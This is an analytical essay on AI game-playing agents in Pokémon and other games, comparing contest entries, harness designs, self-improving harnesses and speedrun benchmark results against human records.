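The finished agent plays from the pixels on the screen and uses no language model. The scripts had already transferred the language model's knowledge of Emerald to the agent's networks. Those networks had trained only on this route, so Bae would presumably have to repeat the whole process to get past the second gym. The 40 minutes also cover only the final run, not the training before it.

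However, what I would call a specialist here was built mostly with a general model. Dividing up the route, writing the tests and repairing the scripts is the sort of work that a team of engineers would otherwise have spent the summer on. If language models can do it, one person can concentrate much more effort on one game than before, and better general models will make specialists cheaper to build.

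### Rewards, maps and guidebooks

Hamburg PokéRunners, a team of three, came second without any scripts to imitate. According to an account by one of its members (Urdu, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025*), the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and limits how much the agent's behaviour can change at once. The network received a shrunken greyscale picture of the game, the character's coordinates and the name of the current area. It also had an internal memory that carried information from one moment to the next.

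The team also gave it a list of 38 zeros and ones, which they called a milestone vector. Each entry recorded whether the agent had already reached a certain place or point in the story. This matters in Emerald because the route doubles back on itself. In Oldale Town, the player first has to go north to fight a rival, then south to return to the laboratory, and later west to the next city. The screen and coordinates are the same on each visit, so they aren't enough to determine which way to go. The milestone vector is different each time, so the network can learn a different direction for each visit. According to the team, the vector also made the agent more robust to the game's randomness and to irregular delays in the contest software. When the agent walked too far, it turned back.

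The team rewarded the agent for passing milestones, entering new areas and exploring new squares, and also for earning money, healing, gaining levels and doing damage with attacks. The team also tried penalties, such as a small one for every step, but they all made the agent fall back on safe behaviour and stop making progress. Since the team had little computing power, it trained several small models for different parts of the route and switched between them during the run.

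All of this is detailed work on one game, and it doesn't always succeed. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents trained with PPO on Pokémon Red tend to get caught in loops, open menus repeatedly, or wander. Its system adds several safeguards against this, and its tasks are leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against the rival. This work came five months after the contest, on a similar game. PPO alone evidently doesn't get an agent to a gym in 75 minutes, so Hamburg's time must owe much to the rewards and the milestone vector.

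The third-placed entry, by Anthony Sistilli under the name anthonys, kept the language model as the player but had software handle most of the navigation. The software read from the game's memory which squares the character could walk on and laid them out as a grid. It then found a shortest path with A*, a standard search algorithm that avoids searching the whole map by always extending the partly explored path with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The rest of the harness was similarly tailored to the game, with a separate prompt for each of the route's seven phases, a fixed sequence of button presses to get out of battle menus when the model was stuck in them, and a check for whether the character had stood still for several turns.

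Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its pathfinder also used A*, but only on squares that had already come into view during play. The team made up for this with a guidebook that included advice, such as choosing the water-type Mudkip because the first gym leader uses rock types, and pictures of important buildings that are hard to tell apart from outside. The model could switch between a small and a large reasoning budget so that it didn't reason at length about every step along a road.

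Karten and colleagues class the anthonys entry as a pure language-model approach, meaning that nobody trained the model on the game. It still contained a good deal of code written for these few towns. The contest therefore compared different ways of engineering an agent for one game. An agent without any such engineering would not have appeared in the results, since the organisers found that models without a harness made practically no progress.

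### Why the best of many attempts is fast

A contest also produces fast times because the best time improves as people make more attempts, which would happen even if no team learned anything from one month to the next.

Suppose that a single attempt to reach the first gym typically takes 120 minutes, but attempts vary a lot. To be specific, suppose that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, that the median time is 120 minutes, and that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. About two thirds of attempts then take between 73 and 198 minutes. (These are invented figures, chosen only to be roughly in the range of the contest.) If $n$ people make independent attempts, the typical best time is

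$$T_n = 120\,e^{0.5\,m_n},$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the smallest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1, 10 and 100 draws, $m_n$ is 0, about −1.54 and about −2.51. The typical best time is therefore 120 minutes for one attempt, 56 for ten and 34 for a hundred.

Nobody in this example got better at Pokémon. The typical attempt still takes two hours, but the headline time would fall from 120 minutes to 34. Only about 22% of single attempts would beat the average player's 82 minutes, but with ten attempts, the chance that at least one does is 92%. One agent can therefore beat the average player while most agents remain well short of that level. Something like this happened in the real contest, where the best agent was twice as fast as the average player and 16 of the 22 teams never reached the end.

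More attempts also bring diminishing gains. The first tenfold increase saves about an hour, and the second saves a little over 20 minutes. Under the formula, only about one attempt in 13,500 would match the top speedrunner's 18 minutes. The real chance would be even lower, because the formula doesn't account for the minimum time needed to walk the distance and get through the dialogue. Improving the typical attempt is a much more promising way to get near a speedrunner's time.

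How well the best time reflects the agent's ability depends on why the attempts vary. If all the variation comes from the quality of the methods, the winner of ten will take about 56 minutes again. If it all comes from luck, such as which wild creatures appear, the winner will typically take about 120 minutes. If the two contribute equally to the variance, a repeat of the winning run will typically take about 82 minutes. We can't distinguish these cases from the ranking, which gives only one time per team. I doubt that luck explains much of Heatz's lead, since the agent also saved time on average on individual stretches, but 40:13 may well be faster than it would typically achieve.

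Human records are also selected from many attempts. According to GamesRadar+'s *The speedrunner that 'killed' Pokemon Red has retired*, a player known as PokeGuy made 2,800 attempts over six months to set a record in Pokémon Red. An average human time involves no such selection, so comparing it with the best of many agents favors the agents. Comparing that agent with a record set over thousands of attempts may instead put it at a disadvantage, depending on how many runs its team made before submitting one.

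### When the attempts share a starting point

The calculation assumed independent attempts. In practice, people build on the same public code, so they share its strengths and get stuck in the same places. If a hundred teams build their agents from one harness that gets lost in Petalburg Woods, all of them may get lost there.

This is easy to add to the example. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that all attempts have in common. Picking the best attempt helps only with the part that differs between them, so the typical best time becomes

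$$T_n = 120\,e^{0.5\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n}.$$

| Attempts | Independent | Three quarters of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 min | 120 min |
| 10 | 56 min | 82 min |
| 100 | 34 min | 64 min |

With three quarters of the variance shared, a hundred attempts do worse than ten independent ones. They are worth about six.

Such sharing was common in the battling track. Agents fought on a copy of Pokémon Showdown, a simulator that people use for competitive battles, under two sets of rules, one based on the first generation of the games and the other on the ninth. Eight teams qualified for the final tournament under each set, and 13 of the 16 places went to teams that had extended the organisers' public RL agents. Both finalists under the first-generation rules had done so. The winner, PA-Agent, trained its agents for six further rounds on battles between models. The runner-up, 4thLesson,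 started from a finished public model and changed the optimiser and part of the network.

The scores are consistent with this. Many entrants scored slightly above the best public agent. The organisers had kept some stronger agents private, and the few teams that could compete with those scored clearly higher than the rest. One of them was Patrick Mariglia's Foul Play, which used no RL. It searches possible future moves and guesses the opponent's hidden information from clues such as the damage an attack does. It came first under the ninth-generation rules, winning the final by 50 battles to 14.

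The public agents may still have helped the contest, because a good baseline improves everybody's starting point, which the table leaves out. If sharing code cut the median from 120 minutes to 60, a hundred closely related attempts would have a typical best of 32 minutes, slightly better than a hundred independent ones that started from scratch. But when teams build on the same code, the number of teams is a poor measure of how many different approaches they tried. The organisers seem to have been aware of this, since they barred exact copies of their baselines from winning prizes. The starter kit for the speedrunning track contained a language-model agent, but neither of the two fastest teams used that approach.

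The effort was also small. First prize in the speedrunning track was $1,500 plus $700 in cloud credits. Participation peaked during the autumn university term, when students could work on their entries as course projects. A company determined to build a fast Emerald agent could spend much more.

### A contest with stricter rules

The Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 had more attempts and much lower scores. It received 685 submissions from 117 teams, or about six per team, according to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*. Entrants built language-model agents for four games: Pokémon Red, Super Mario, the strategy game StarCraft II and the number puzzle 2048. One division allowed models of any size, and the other limited them to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

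The organisers ruled out most of what had worked in the Emerald race. They disqualified agents with routes, coordinates or scripted behaviour tailored to the public test, and agents that added new high-level actions. An agent that used its language model too little in a game scored zero for that game. The organisers also ran the final evaluation partly on hidden test cases, and noted that scores there are usually lower than on the live leaderboard.

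Among the six prize winners, the best score for Pokémon Red was 0.286 out of 1, and three scored zero. The winners' scores of 0.143 and 0.286 appear to represent one and two milestones out of seven. One team got a perfect 1.0 in StarCraft II, but the best overall score was 0.346, out of a maximum of 0.90 under the published weights.

The two contests used different games and scoring, so we can't tell from the gap between their results exactly how much the rules lowered scores. The gap does show that hundreds of attempts aren't enough to solve a game. In the best-of-many calculation, more attempts help because some of them are very good, and strict rules can eliminate exactly those attempts. AIcrowd writes that agents improved steadily during the contest, but the announcement gives only final scores, so we can't tell whether the improvement was fast or had levelled off by the end.

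### Times since the contest

Heatz's 40:13 was still the best agent time when Karten and colleagues published their results in March 2026. They also turned the speedrunning track into a test that researchers can run on their own machines. No faster leaderboard time seems to have appeared since then, though this may only be because fewer people try without a deadline or prize. Young (2026) reports in *Pokemon Emerald speedrunning has been changed forever* that a human player set a new world record for Emerald in February 2026 thanks to a particular Mudkip that everyone had overlooked for 21 years.

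*ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant later work, tests something slightly different. Its agent learns Emerald from internet videos. It sees only the screen, with no data from the game's memory, and plays by pressing buttons. When it gets stuck, it looks for videos that resemble what it has recently seen. The videos don't show which buttons the player pressed, so the system trains a second network to infer the presses from changes in the picture. This network learns from the agent's own play, where the presses are known. The system then labels the videos with the inferred presses and learns to imitate the players.

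ASH also picks out key moments, which are scenes that recur in many videos, and tracks which ones it has already passed. This serves much the same purpose as Hamburg's milestone vector, but nobody has to write the list by hand. After eight hours of play, ASH had passed 11.2 of 12 milestones on average, compared with 9.3 for the strongest alternative that Schneider and colleagues tested. The same procedure reached 9.9 of 12 milestones in a Zelda game, which suggests that some of the manual work behind the Emerald race can be automated. But these milestones differ from the contest's 15, and the result measures how far the agent got in eight hours, not whether an agent could now beat 40 minutes.

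## How much the software around the model contributes

The language-model entries in the Emerald race differed in both model and harness, but other experiments kept one of the two fixed. These experiments don't give a single percentage for the harness's contribution, because that contribution depends on how good the model is and how much help it already has.

### Keeping the model or the harness fixed

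Karten and colleagues compared six Pokémon systems as they stood in mid-2025: the three streams, Nunu AI, general-purpose coding agents, and their own. They compared the systems on fine-tuning and on their four headings for a harness. None of the models had been fine-tuned for the game, but the harnesses differed under all four headings. For example, Claude's harness had a pathfinder, while the GPT harness had only buttons and a small map that the model drew. Nunu AI's model received the game's full state, including items and characters.

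Karten and colleagues also tested models on the route to Emerald's first gym. Without a harness, leading models completed about 0% of it. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in conversations. Schneider and colleagues got a similar result on Emerald with general-purpose Qwen models, whose progress stopped near zero within minutes.

A second comparison used Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are harnesses for programming work. They ran on the same models that succeeded in the organisers' own harness, but over thousands of decisions they lost track of the game. They often proceeded as if they had done things they hadn't, and then couldn't identify where they were in the story.

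The coding agents failed even though they also received the picture, a map, the team and the contents of the bag, and had a pathfinder. They differed from the organisers' harness mainly in memory and feedback. The coding agents relied on whatever fitted into the model's context, while the harness kept a permanent store of discoveries. The harness also made separate calls to the model to plan the route, to check whether an objective was really complete, and to compare the agent's beliefs with correct map data when the agent got stuck. Karten and colleagues don't report removing these parts one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most.

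The agent sometimes did worse when it could look things up in a wiki, because it found contradictory advice or applied advice meant for a different version of the game. The baselines don't include the wiki.

They then ran five models in the organisers' harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, with a mean of about 2 hours 24 minutes, or 1.8 times the average player's time. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions but took longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, at three to four times the cost of the Gemini models, and GPT-5.2 fell between Gemini and Claude in both time and cost. Some of these models came out after the contest closed, so their times aren't a baseline for the entrants' results.

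In one rough comparison, Deepest's contest entry used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished in 2:04:29, about 20 minutes faster than the newer Flash model's mean in the organisers' harness. Deepest's guidebook and pathfinder may have more than made up for the older model. But a contest entry is usually a team's best run, which gives it an advantage over a mean.

The clearest evidence about the model alone comes from Zhang's Crystal race, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the same harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. The gap was largest at a lighthouse with holes in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro first thought the holes were dangerous, but after trying everything safer it stepped into one, which was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept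 its wrong assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the badge. Each model ran only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Seven aids in Pokémon Red

In April 2025 an anonymous hobbyist tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red and described the results in *Research Notes*. The hobbyist started with a basic harness that Hershey had made public, which was simpler than the one on his stream, then watched the models fail, added something to the harness, and watched again.

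| Aid | What it fixed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates drawn on the screenshot | Claude could tell the walking tool which square it meant | It still used the tool only now and then |
| Labels that the model could attach to squares | It stopped forgetting where it had seen the Pokémon Center | A wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions |
| Coloured marks on squares already visited | Slightly better exploration | The model mostly kept going where it wanted to go |
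| Colours for blocked and open squares | Fewer attempts to walk through tables | Models still mistook open ground for buildings |
| The name of the current location, read from memory | Less guessing about which town it was in | Models argued that the name was wrong until the prompt forbade it |
| A second model call as critic | It ended some loops | It sometimes adopted the player's false beliefs |
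| Text maps drawn by the model | Nothing, and they probably did harm | The maps were inconsistent and often pointed the wrong way |

Few of these aids worked by themselves. The labels, for example, needed forceful instructions in the prompt, because a model that has just walked through a door doesn't predict that it will need to remember the door. Prompting Claude to perform a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up to try another, worked surprisingly well. Claude then made much better use of the coloured marks in Viridian Forest, though it lost confidence just short of the exit.

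The models also had different strengths and weaknesses. On one of several tries, o3 walked straight to the staircase in the opening room, which the hobbyist had never seen another model do. But o3 also stuck to its mistakes, and once spent hundreds of actions searching a narrow strip of the professor's laboratory because it had misjudged the position of some objects by a few squares. Claude read the screen less accurately than Gemini but was quicker to notice when its earlier claims made no sense. After these tests, the hobbyist wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness, even though Gemini was far ahead on the streams at the time.

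The hobbyist's notes are thin evidence and are best read as a list of plausible causes to test. The hobbyist made a small number of short runs, changed the prompt along the way, and published no success rates. Two thousand steps cost about $30 and took a few hours, which was typically enough to choose a first creature and reach the next town, or to make a decent attempt at the forest.

Using a fixed harness can also bias a comparison between models. The three models had the same aids, but the hobbyist had to present them differently. Gemini reliably took in the picture only when the text was joined into one block. o3 didn't consistently read information returned by a tool call, so the hobbyist had to put the text and picture in a follow-up message. Sending all three models exactly the same messages would have favoured Claude, because Anthropic had designed the format for it.

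### The Jev runs

The hobbyist added a few aids over some weeks. In September 2026 the developer Andrew Boyd took the same approach much further with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks one and reports how confident it is. It isn't a language model, and it can't read the screen or write text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Boyd's project page says that Jev finished Red on 23 September, after less than a week.

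Claude Opus 5 acted as Jev's coach. It monitored the game's log and, when Jev got stuck, changed the options, their wording or the facts attached to them. Viewers sent tips through the chat, and the useful ones also went into the options. The project page listed 474 changes to the harness, most of them with the failure that prompted them. In one failure, Jev walked into a closed entrance 53 times. In another, it crossed the same ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes.

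Such failures are easy to turn into rules because the log shows the same action repeated with no result. A coach who knows why the action fails can remove it from the list of options or add the fact that the entrance is shut. Jev then won't repeat that mistake, even though it has learned nothing itself. The correction stays in the harness for the rest of the game, and after enough corrections the harness holds a detailed record of what can go wrong in Pokémon Red.

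Claude cut the text Jev received by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words, following TypeSafe's notes on the model. Another change made the harness request a decision every six seconds, instead of about once a second, when Jev was in a loop. This saved money but presumably did little to end the loop.

Jev only chose from the list of options, while the harness produced the list and carried out each choice. A second project, by Christian Mathiesen at the company Frigade, shows that the harness contributed more than Jev did. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons itself and "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins. He then built a harness that reads the game's memory, lists the legal options and has Jev pick one. If the list includes going to the next town, Jev can complete the whole walk by picking one of a handful of options.

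It's therefore hard to say how much Jev contributed to the victory. The natural control would be a player that picks from the same lists at random. It would lose many battles but eventually leave every room, and if it got most of the way through the game, the lists would explain most of Jev's progress. Tom's Hardware mentions no such test, and its account of the run relies on what Boyd published. Jev also had help from Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, on a game that Claude models know well. The result is best described as a joint effort by Jev, Claude, Boyd and the audience.

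### From human engineers to self-improving harnesses

Zhang's streams moved through similar stages more slowly. For Blue, he wrote the specialised helpers himself. Starting with Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow that he streamed in 2025, he gave Gemini general tools for writing programs and creating its own helpers. Gemini built pathfinders and a battle adviser without being told to. During the final league, it repeatedly revised the adviser's instructions, sometimes adding rules and sometimes starting again from a shorter version. It needed at least 18 attempts at each of the first four opponents, then beat the champion on its fourth try.

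Continual Harness, which Zhang developed with Karten and others, automates the part that he had still been doing by hand. The agent starts with the screenshot, the buttons, a generic prompt and a text map of its immediate surroundings. At regular intervals, a second call to the same model, the refiner, reads the recent record of play and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, or an objective that isn't getting any closer. The refiner then goes through four parts of the harness:

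- It rewrites the prompt to address the failures it found.
- It creates, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are separate model calls with instructions for one job, such as battles.
- It saves successful sequences as skills, meaning reusable routines or programs, and repairs those that crashed.
- It adds facts to the memory and corrects outdated ones.

The new harness takes effect on the next step, and the game continues. For example, if the agent has spent fifty steps walking between two ledges, the refiner might write a small pathfinding program and a note that the northern ledge can be crossed only from above. If the program crashes, the refiner can fix it in its next round.

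Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Pokémon Red and on Emerald up to the third gym, a stretch with 31 milestones. They ran three sizes of Gemini 3 with at least three runs per condition. The table gives the median results for the 24-hour Emerald runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 (starting from an earlier run's harness) |
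| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3% to 13%, similar or higher cost |

The left column qualifies the earlier finding that models achieve about 0% without a harness. Gemini 3 Pro got almost to the third gym with little more than a local text map and a generic prompt. The text map does help substantially, because it is drawn from the game's memory and marks walls, characters and walkable squares, including a few just off the screen. The models were also newer than many of those that had shaped people's views of what a harness was for. Still, a strong model evidently doesn't need an elaborate harness to get through the first few towns.

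The table also shows why nobody can assign a fixed share of the score to the harness. Flash-Lite with the minimal harness scores 20%, and Pro with the self-improving harness scores 100%. If we change the model first, the model adds 78 points and the harness adds 2. If we change the harness first, it subtracts 7 to 17 points, and the model then adds 87 to 97. The self-improving harness could add little to Pro's score because Pro was already near the ceiling, but it cut Pro's cost by 40%.

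Flash-Lite probably did worse because using a harness takes skill. A model that can't identify why it is stuck writes bad notes and faulty programs, then has to rely on them as it plays. Even Pro left most of its skills unused and seldom looked up its stored memories. A small set of pathfinding programs helped most. Karten, Zhang and colleagues found that, for the best tenth of these programs, the extra distance compared with the shortest possible routes fell from nearly half at the start of a run to less than 10%.

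A self-improving harness still fell short of one that experts had built by hand, which included a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Karten, Zhang and colleagues report that the self-improving harness closed most of the gap in button presses, and that the remaining gap was mostly in battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

It's less clear whether the improvements carry over to a new game of Red. The main text of *Continual Harness* reports that agents that inherited a harness from an earlier run, and kept refining it, were more efficient at every milestone than those that started from nothing. An appendix describes the same agents falling behind those that started from nothing, and eventually behind the minimal harness. They had stopped using the inherited sub-agents and switched to new ones that nobody had debugged. The two accounts contradict each other, so I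 put little weight on the Red result until someone repeats it. On Emerald, the agents kept using what they had inherited.

### The test a change has to pass

Continual Harness doesn't test an edit before adopting it. If the refiner writes something false into the prompt, the agent plays with it until the refiner catches the error in a later round. An episode from the Yellow Legacy stream shows what can happen when a model changes its own tools without testing them first. Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant, which isn't a possible destination, and kept overshooting in the menu. It deleted one of its tools, wrote a new one to operate the menu, and left itself a note to trust the new tool's output. The harness ran such tools only if the list of buttons to press contained the word "tool", but Gemini wrote "Down" there instead. The tool never ran, the cursor moved down, and Gemini mistook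 this for the tool's output. It sent the same request 842 times and spent about three and a half hours in the menu.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe a more cautious loop. (They work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and have no connection with the Gemini stream.) Their agents do office and programming tasks. The model attempts one set of tasks and sorts its failures by cause, then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. Every edit goes through a test on those tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. If $\Delta_{in}$ and $\Delta_{ho}$ are the changes in the number of tasks passed on the first and second sets, the edit is accepted only if

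$$\Delta_{in}\ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{ho}\ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{in},\Delta_{ho})>0.$$

An edit that gains ten tasks on one set and loses one on the other is therefore rejected.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness scored higher in all nine combinations. The smallest overall gain was 3.5 percentage points, for the model GLM-5 on software repair. The largest was 40.6 points, from 44.4% to 85.0%, for the same model on AppWorld, which tests tasks involving several apps. Many of the accepted edits were advice that would also have helped the Pokémon agents. One was an instruction not to repeat a failed command without changing something, and another interrupted the model after 50 tool calls with a prompt to review its progress.

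The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the second set of tasks helps determine which edits are accepted, even though the model never sees it. An edit with no real effect is about as likely to raise each of the two scores as to lower it. Such an edit passes a little more than a quarter of the time, and each time it passes, the recorded score goes up by luck. On the command-line benchmark, the second set contained only about 21 tasks with two attempts each. Luck could account for much of a 3-point gain, but it can't plausibly produce a gain of 40 points.

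A gate like this would be expensive in Pokémon. Testing an edit with one full run each of the old and new harness would cost about $260 at the price of the Pro runs, and a single 24-hour run can involve many edits. It would be cheaper to save the game before a difficult stretch and replay only that part with both harnesses, but Karten, Zhang and colleagues chose not to reset the game because many real tasks can't be retried. Later designs add other safeguards. *Prime Agent* (2026) adopts the editable memory, skills and sub-agents of Continual Harness but keeps old versions so that a bad edit can be undone. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a proposed harness replaces the current one only after an evaluator has checked that it is an improvement and still handles what used to work.

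### Whether machine time can replace the engineers

Zhang's team refined the Gemini harness over thousands of hours of play. A Continual Harness run on Emerald takes a day, costs about $130, and produces working pathfinders that no person wrote, so some of the engineering is now automated. The same is true of Boyd's project, where Claude made changes that a programmer would otherwise have made after reading the log, and of the winning entry in the Emerald contest.

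But a day of machine time didn't replace all of those hours. Pro had already reached 98% of the milestones with the minimal harness, so refinement made a run more efficient without getting the agent much further. Nobody has yet shown that the loop could take an agent through the long middle of the game, where the streams lost most of their time. The loop's designers had also watched Gemini play three whole games, so they knew that an agent needs notes, sub-agents and reusable programs, and which signs of trouble to look for. Without that knowledge, the same machine time would probably have produced much less improvement.

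The approach also needs a strong model. If better models are better at repairing their own harnesses, a low score will be less useful for predicting how long a benchmark will last. Karten has since applied the method to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and reports in a post also titled *Continual Harness* that 62% of the agent's actions across 25 games came from skills it had saved. This doesn't show that the skills were good, but it suggests that the loop can at least operate outside Pokémon.

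Many researchers are now working on such loops. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites at least seven methods for improving harnesses automatically that appeared between July and October 2026. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the open problem is now how to keep automatic improvements from overfitting to the test tasks, raising costs, hiding failures, or breaking the harness in rare but important cases.

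Automatic refinement can also change the model, so that a lesson about Pokémon first written in the harness ends up in the model's weights. In a further experiment, Karten, Zhang and colleagues had an open model, Gemma 4, play Red inside the self-improving harness. A stronger Gemini model corrected Gemma's worst decisions, and they trained Gemma on those corrections. The untrained model made no progress from its starting point, while the trained versions in five runs advanced over successive rounds. Some of these runs started at the beginning of the game and others in the middle.

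### What counts as the system under test

People who follow these runs disagree about whether a harness is outside help. Those who think it is find Pokémon scores interesting because a good score suggests that a model can pursue a long task without supervision. In their view, a score doesn't suggest this if the harness is full of fixes for Rock Tunnel, because someone has already found the problems there and the score mostly measures how thorough that person was. The next task will have different problems. On this view, a run with Hershey's fairly light harness is more informative than a faster run with a heavy one, and the Jev run provides very little evidence about Jev.

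The other side can reply that a model can't play without a harness. A language model needs software to press a button or remember what happened yesterday, and even the format of the messages favours one model over another, as the hobbyist found with o3. People also use models with such software in practice. Programmers, for example, use them inside products such as Claude Code, with files, tools and a person to answer questions. On this view, anyone who wants to know what AI can accomplish, whether to use it or to guard against it, should test the best system that people are likely to build. Karten and colleagues take a similar position, describing their results as the joint capability of model and harness.

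I think both sides are right, but about different claims. The claim that a model is better than the last one should be tested with the same harness on both, and a light harness leaves more for the model to do. The claim that AI can now finish a game in an hour is about the whole system, so any harness is allowed as long as its cost is reported. The problem comes when someone uses a result about the whole system to support a claim about the model. One remedy is to publish both scores, as ARC Prize did when GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another.

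It's harder to decide which aids a light harness may include. *Research Notes* aimed to make up for things that models aren't built for, such as long-term memory and good eyesight, and to leave the reasoning to the models. But an overlay that shows which squares are open also does some of the spatial reasoning. A more practical criterion is whether the aid would be useful in a game that its designer had never seen. A notepad, a zoom tool and the ability to run code would meet this criterion, while a route guide and Jev's list of options would not.

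Even this doesn't settle everything, because a model can already know what the guide says. Anthropic presented its FireRed run as a sign that Fable 5 needs less scaffolding, and it probably does. But when Hu repeated the early part of that run, the model planned errands that the game hadn't yet mentioned. The same information would have counted as help if a programmer had put it in the prompt.

With a self-improving harness, an agent can start with an empty notebook and write its own pathfinder during the run. It seems fair to count that pathfinder as part of the result, since the system under test produced it. But the next agent to inherit it starts with knowledge of the game that it didn't have to discover. On Emerald, Pro agents that inherited a harness reached 96% to 100% of the milestones for $110 to $140 each, but those figures leave out the cost of the earlier run that produced the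 harness.

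## Controlled tests against human speedrun records

SpeedrunBench (Fujinuma et al., 2026) compares agents with people under more controlled conditions than the streams or the Emerald race. Every run of a game starts from the same state, and all models use the same harness, a general programming tool called OpenCode. The score is the number of game frames needed to reach a set goal. Five of the nine games have a verified human record for comparison.

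### Nine games and three settings

In live play, the model sees the current frame and picks the next button or a short series of buttons, much as on the streams. In the two offline settings, the agent works more like the maker of a tool-assisted run. It writes a whole trace without seeing the screen, then learns how many frames the trace took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. It normally has 200 turns and submits one trace at the end of each. In one setting, the agent builds a trace from scratch and has to find a route by itself. In the other, it improves a working but slow trace made by a person, a script or another model.

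All nine games have some reported results, but the amount varies a lot.

| Game | Goal | Human record | Reported results (without extra tests within a turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Blue | First badge | 40,435 frames | Three models finish live; none improves a given trace by more than 1% |
| SuperTux | First level | 26.98 s | Best trace at 118% of the record |
| Super Mario Land | First level | 37.6 s | Best trace at about 126% |
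| SuperTuxKart | Lap of one track | 2:09.22 | All models at 256% to 261% |
| Mario Kart 64 | Lap of one track | Yes, with a shortcut | No model finishes from scratch |
| Super Mario Bros. | First level | Not used | Only experiments on tool-assisted runs of the whole game |
| Tuxemon | First gym | None | A 105,400-frame trace improves by up to 6.9% |
| Astray | First maze | None | Comparison with a 1,697-frame trace |
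| Civilization | Turn 10 | None | No model improves its frame count in 100 turns |

SuperTux, SuperTuxKart and Tuxemon are open-source relatives of Mario, Mario Kart and Pokémon, and models have probably read much less about them.

In SuperTuxKart, the models' laps took 165 to 168 seconds, so the 256% figure implies a record of about 65 seconds. That is half the listed record time, presumably because the listed record covers two laps. In Mario Kart 64, the models drove the whole track, while the record holder used a shortcut that skips most of it, so the gap is largely due to the shortcut.

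### Three models at the first badge

Pokémon Blue is the only game for which Fujinuma and colleagues compare several models in live play. The table converts their frame counts to minutes at 60 frames a second.

| Player | Frames | Game time | Multiple of the record | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 min 14 s | 1.0 | 13 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 min 27 s | 4.0 | 13 of 13 |
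| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 78 min 45 s | 7.0 | 13 of 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 132 min 32 s | 11.8 | 13 of 13 |

All three models would score 100% on a completion metric. Kimi K3, an open model, would score lower because it got stuck around the point where Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex, well before the badge.

It isn't entirely clear whether the game pauses while a model generates its next action. Fujinuma and colleagues write that the agent chooses its actions "while the game runs", which suggests that the game doesn't pause. But they also define each action as advancing the game by one frame, in which case the game doesn't advance until the model acts.

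The frame counts for these runs almost certainly leave out the time the models spent thinking, and there are no wall-clock times. If the game had kept running while the models thought, Opus 5 would have had 44 minutes to think and play. That allows about 270 decisions at ten seconds each, and the models were running at their highest reasoning setting. Hu's run of Fable 5 needed 1,785 turns to win the first badge in FireRed.

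The human record is measured in real time, so the comparison favours the models. Opus 5's 44 minutes is also not comparable to the winning 40:13 in the Emerald race, which used a different game and counted thinking time.

Opus 5 lost a lot of time to two defeats. In an earlier version of the paper, Fujinuma and colleagues note that the model's whole team was defeated once in Viridian Forest and once in the gym. After each defeat it had to walk the same stretch again, whereas a speedrunner would consider the attempt over.

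The order of the three models is less certain than it looks in the table, because each model has only one live time. When Karten and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly on Emerald, its slowest time to the first badge was more than three times its fastest. The whole gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 is also about threefold, although the Emerald times were wall-clock times in a different game.

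### Why a slow starting trace holds agents back

On SuperTux, five of six models finished faster when they built a trace from scratch than when they started from a working one. The working trace came from a live run by GPT-5.6 Sol and took 9,498 frames. After 200 turns, the seven agents that started from it had cut it to between 8,412 and 9,428 frames, a saving of 12% at most. The five models that did better from scratch finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames, about four or five times as fast as when they started from the given trace.

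Super Mario Land gave a similar result. Opus 5 needed 2,835 frames from scratch but 5,385 when it started from a 6,017-frame human run.

Suppose, for example, that the given trace has the character wait 30 frames before jumping over an enemy. Deleting the wait makes the jump happen 30 frames sooner, but the enemy moves with the game's clock and may now be standing where the character lands. Every later input also shifts by 30 frames. A sensible deletion can therefore ruin the rest of the trace, and the agent learns only that the new version got no further than the enemy. If the agent can test only one trace per turn, it does better in the short run by trimming a few frames near the end, so it keeps the slow route. An agent that starts without a trace has no existing route to preserve.

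A chart in the earlier version of SpeedrunBench suggests that much of the slow SuperTux trace consisted of failed lives. One run saved most of its time by removing about ten of them. The large speed-ups on this level therefore depend heavily on avoiding obvious failures, which is much easier than the precise tricks speedrunners use.

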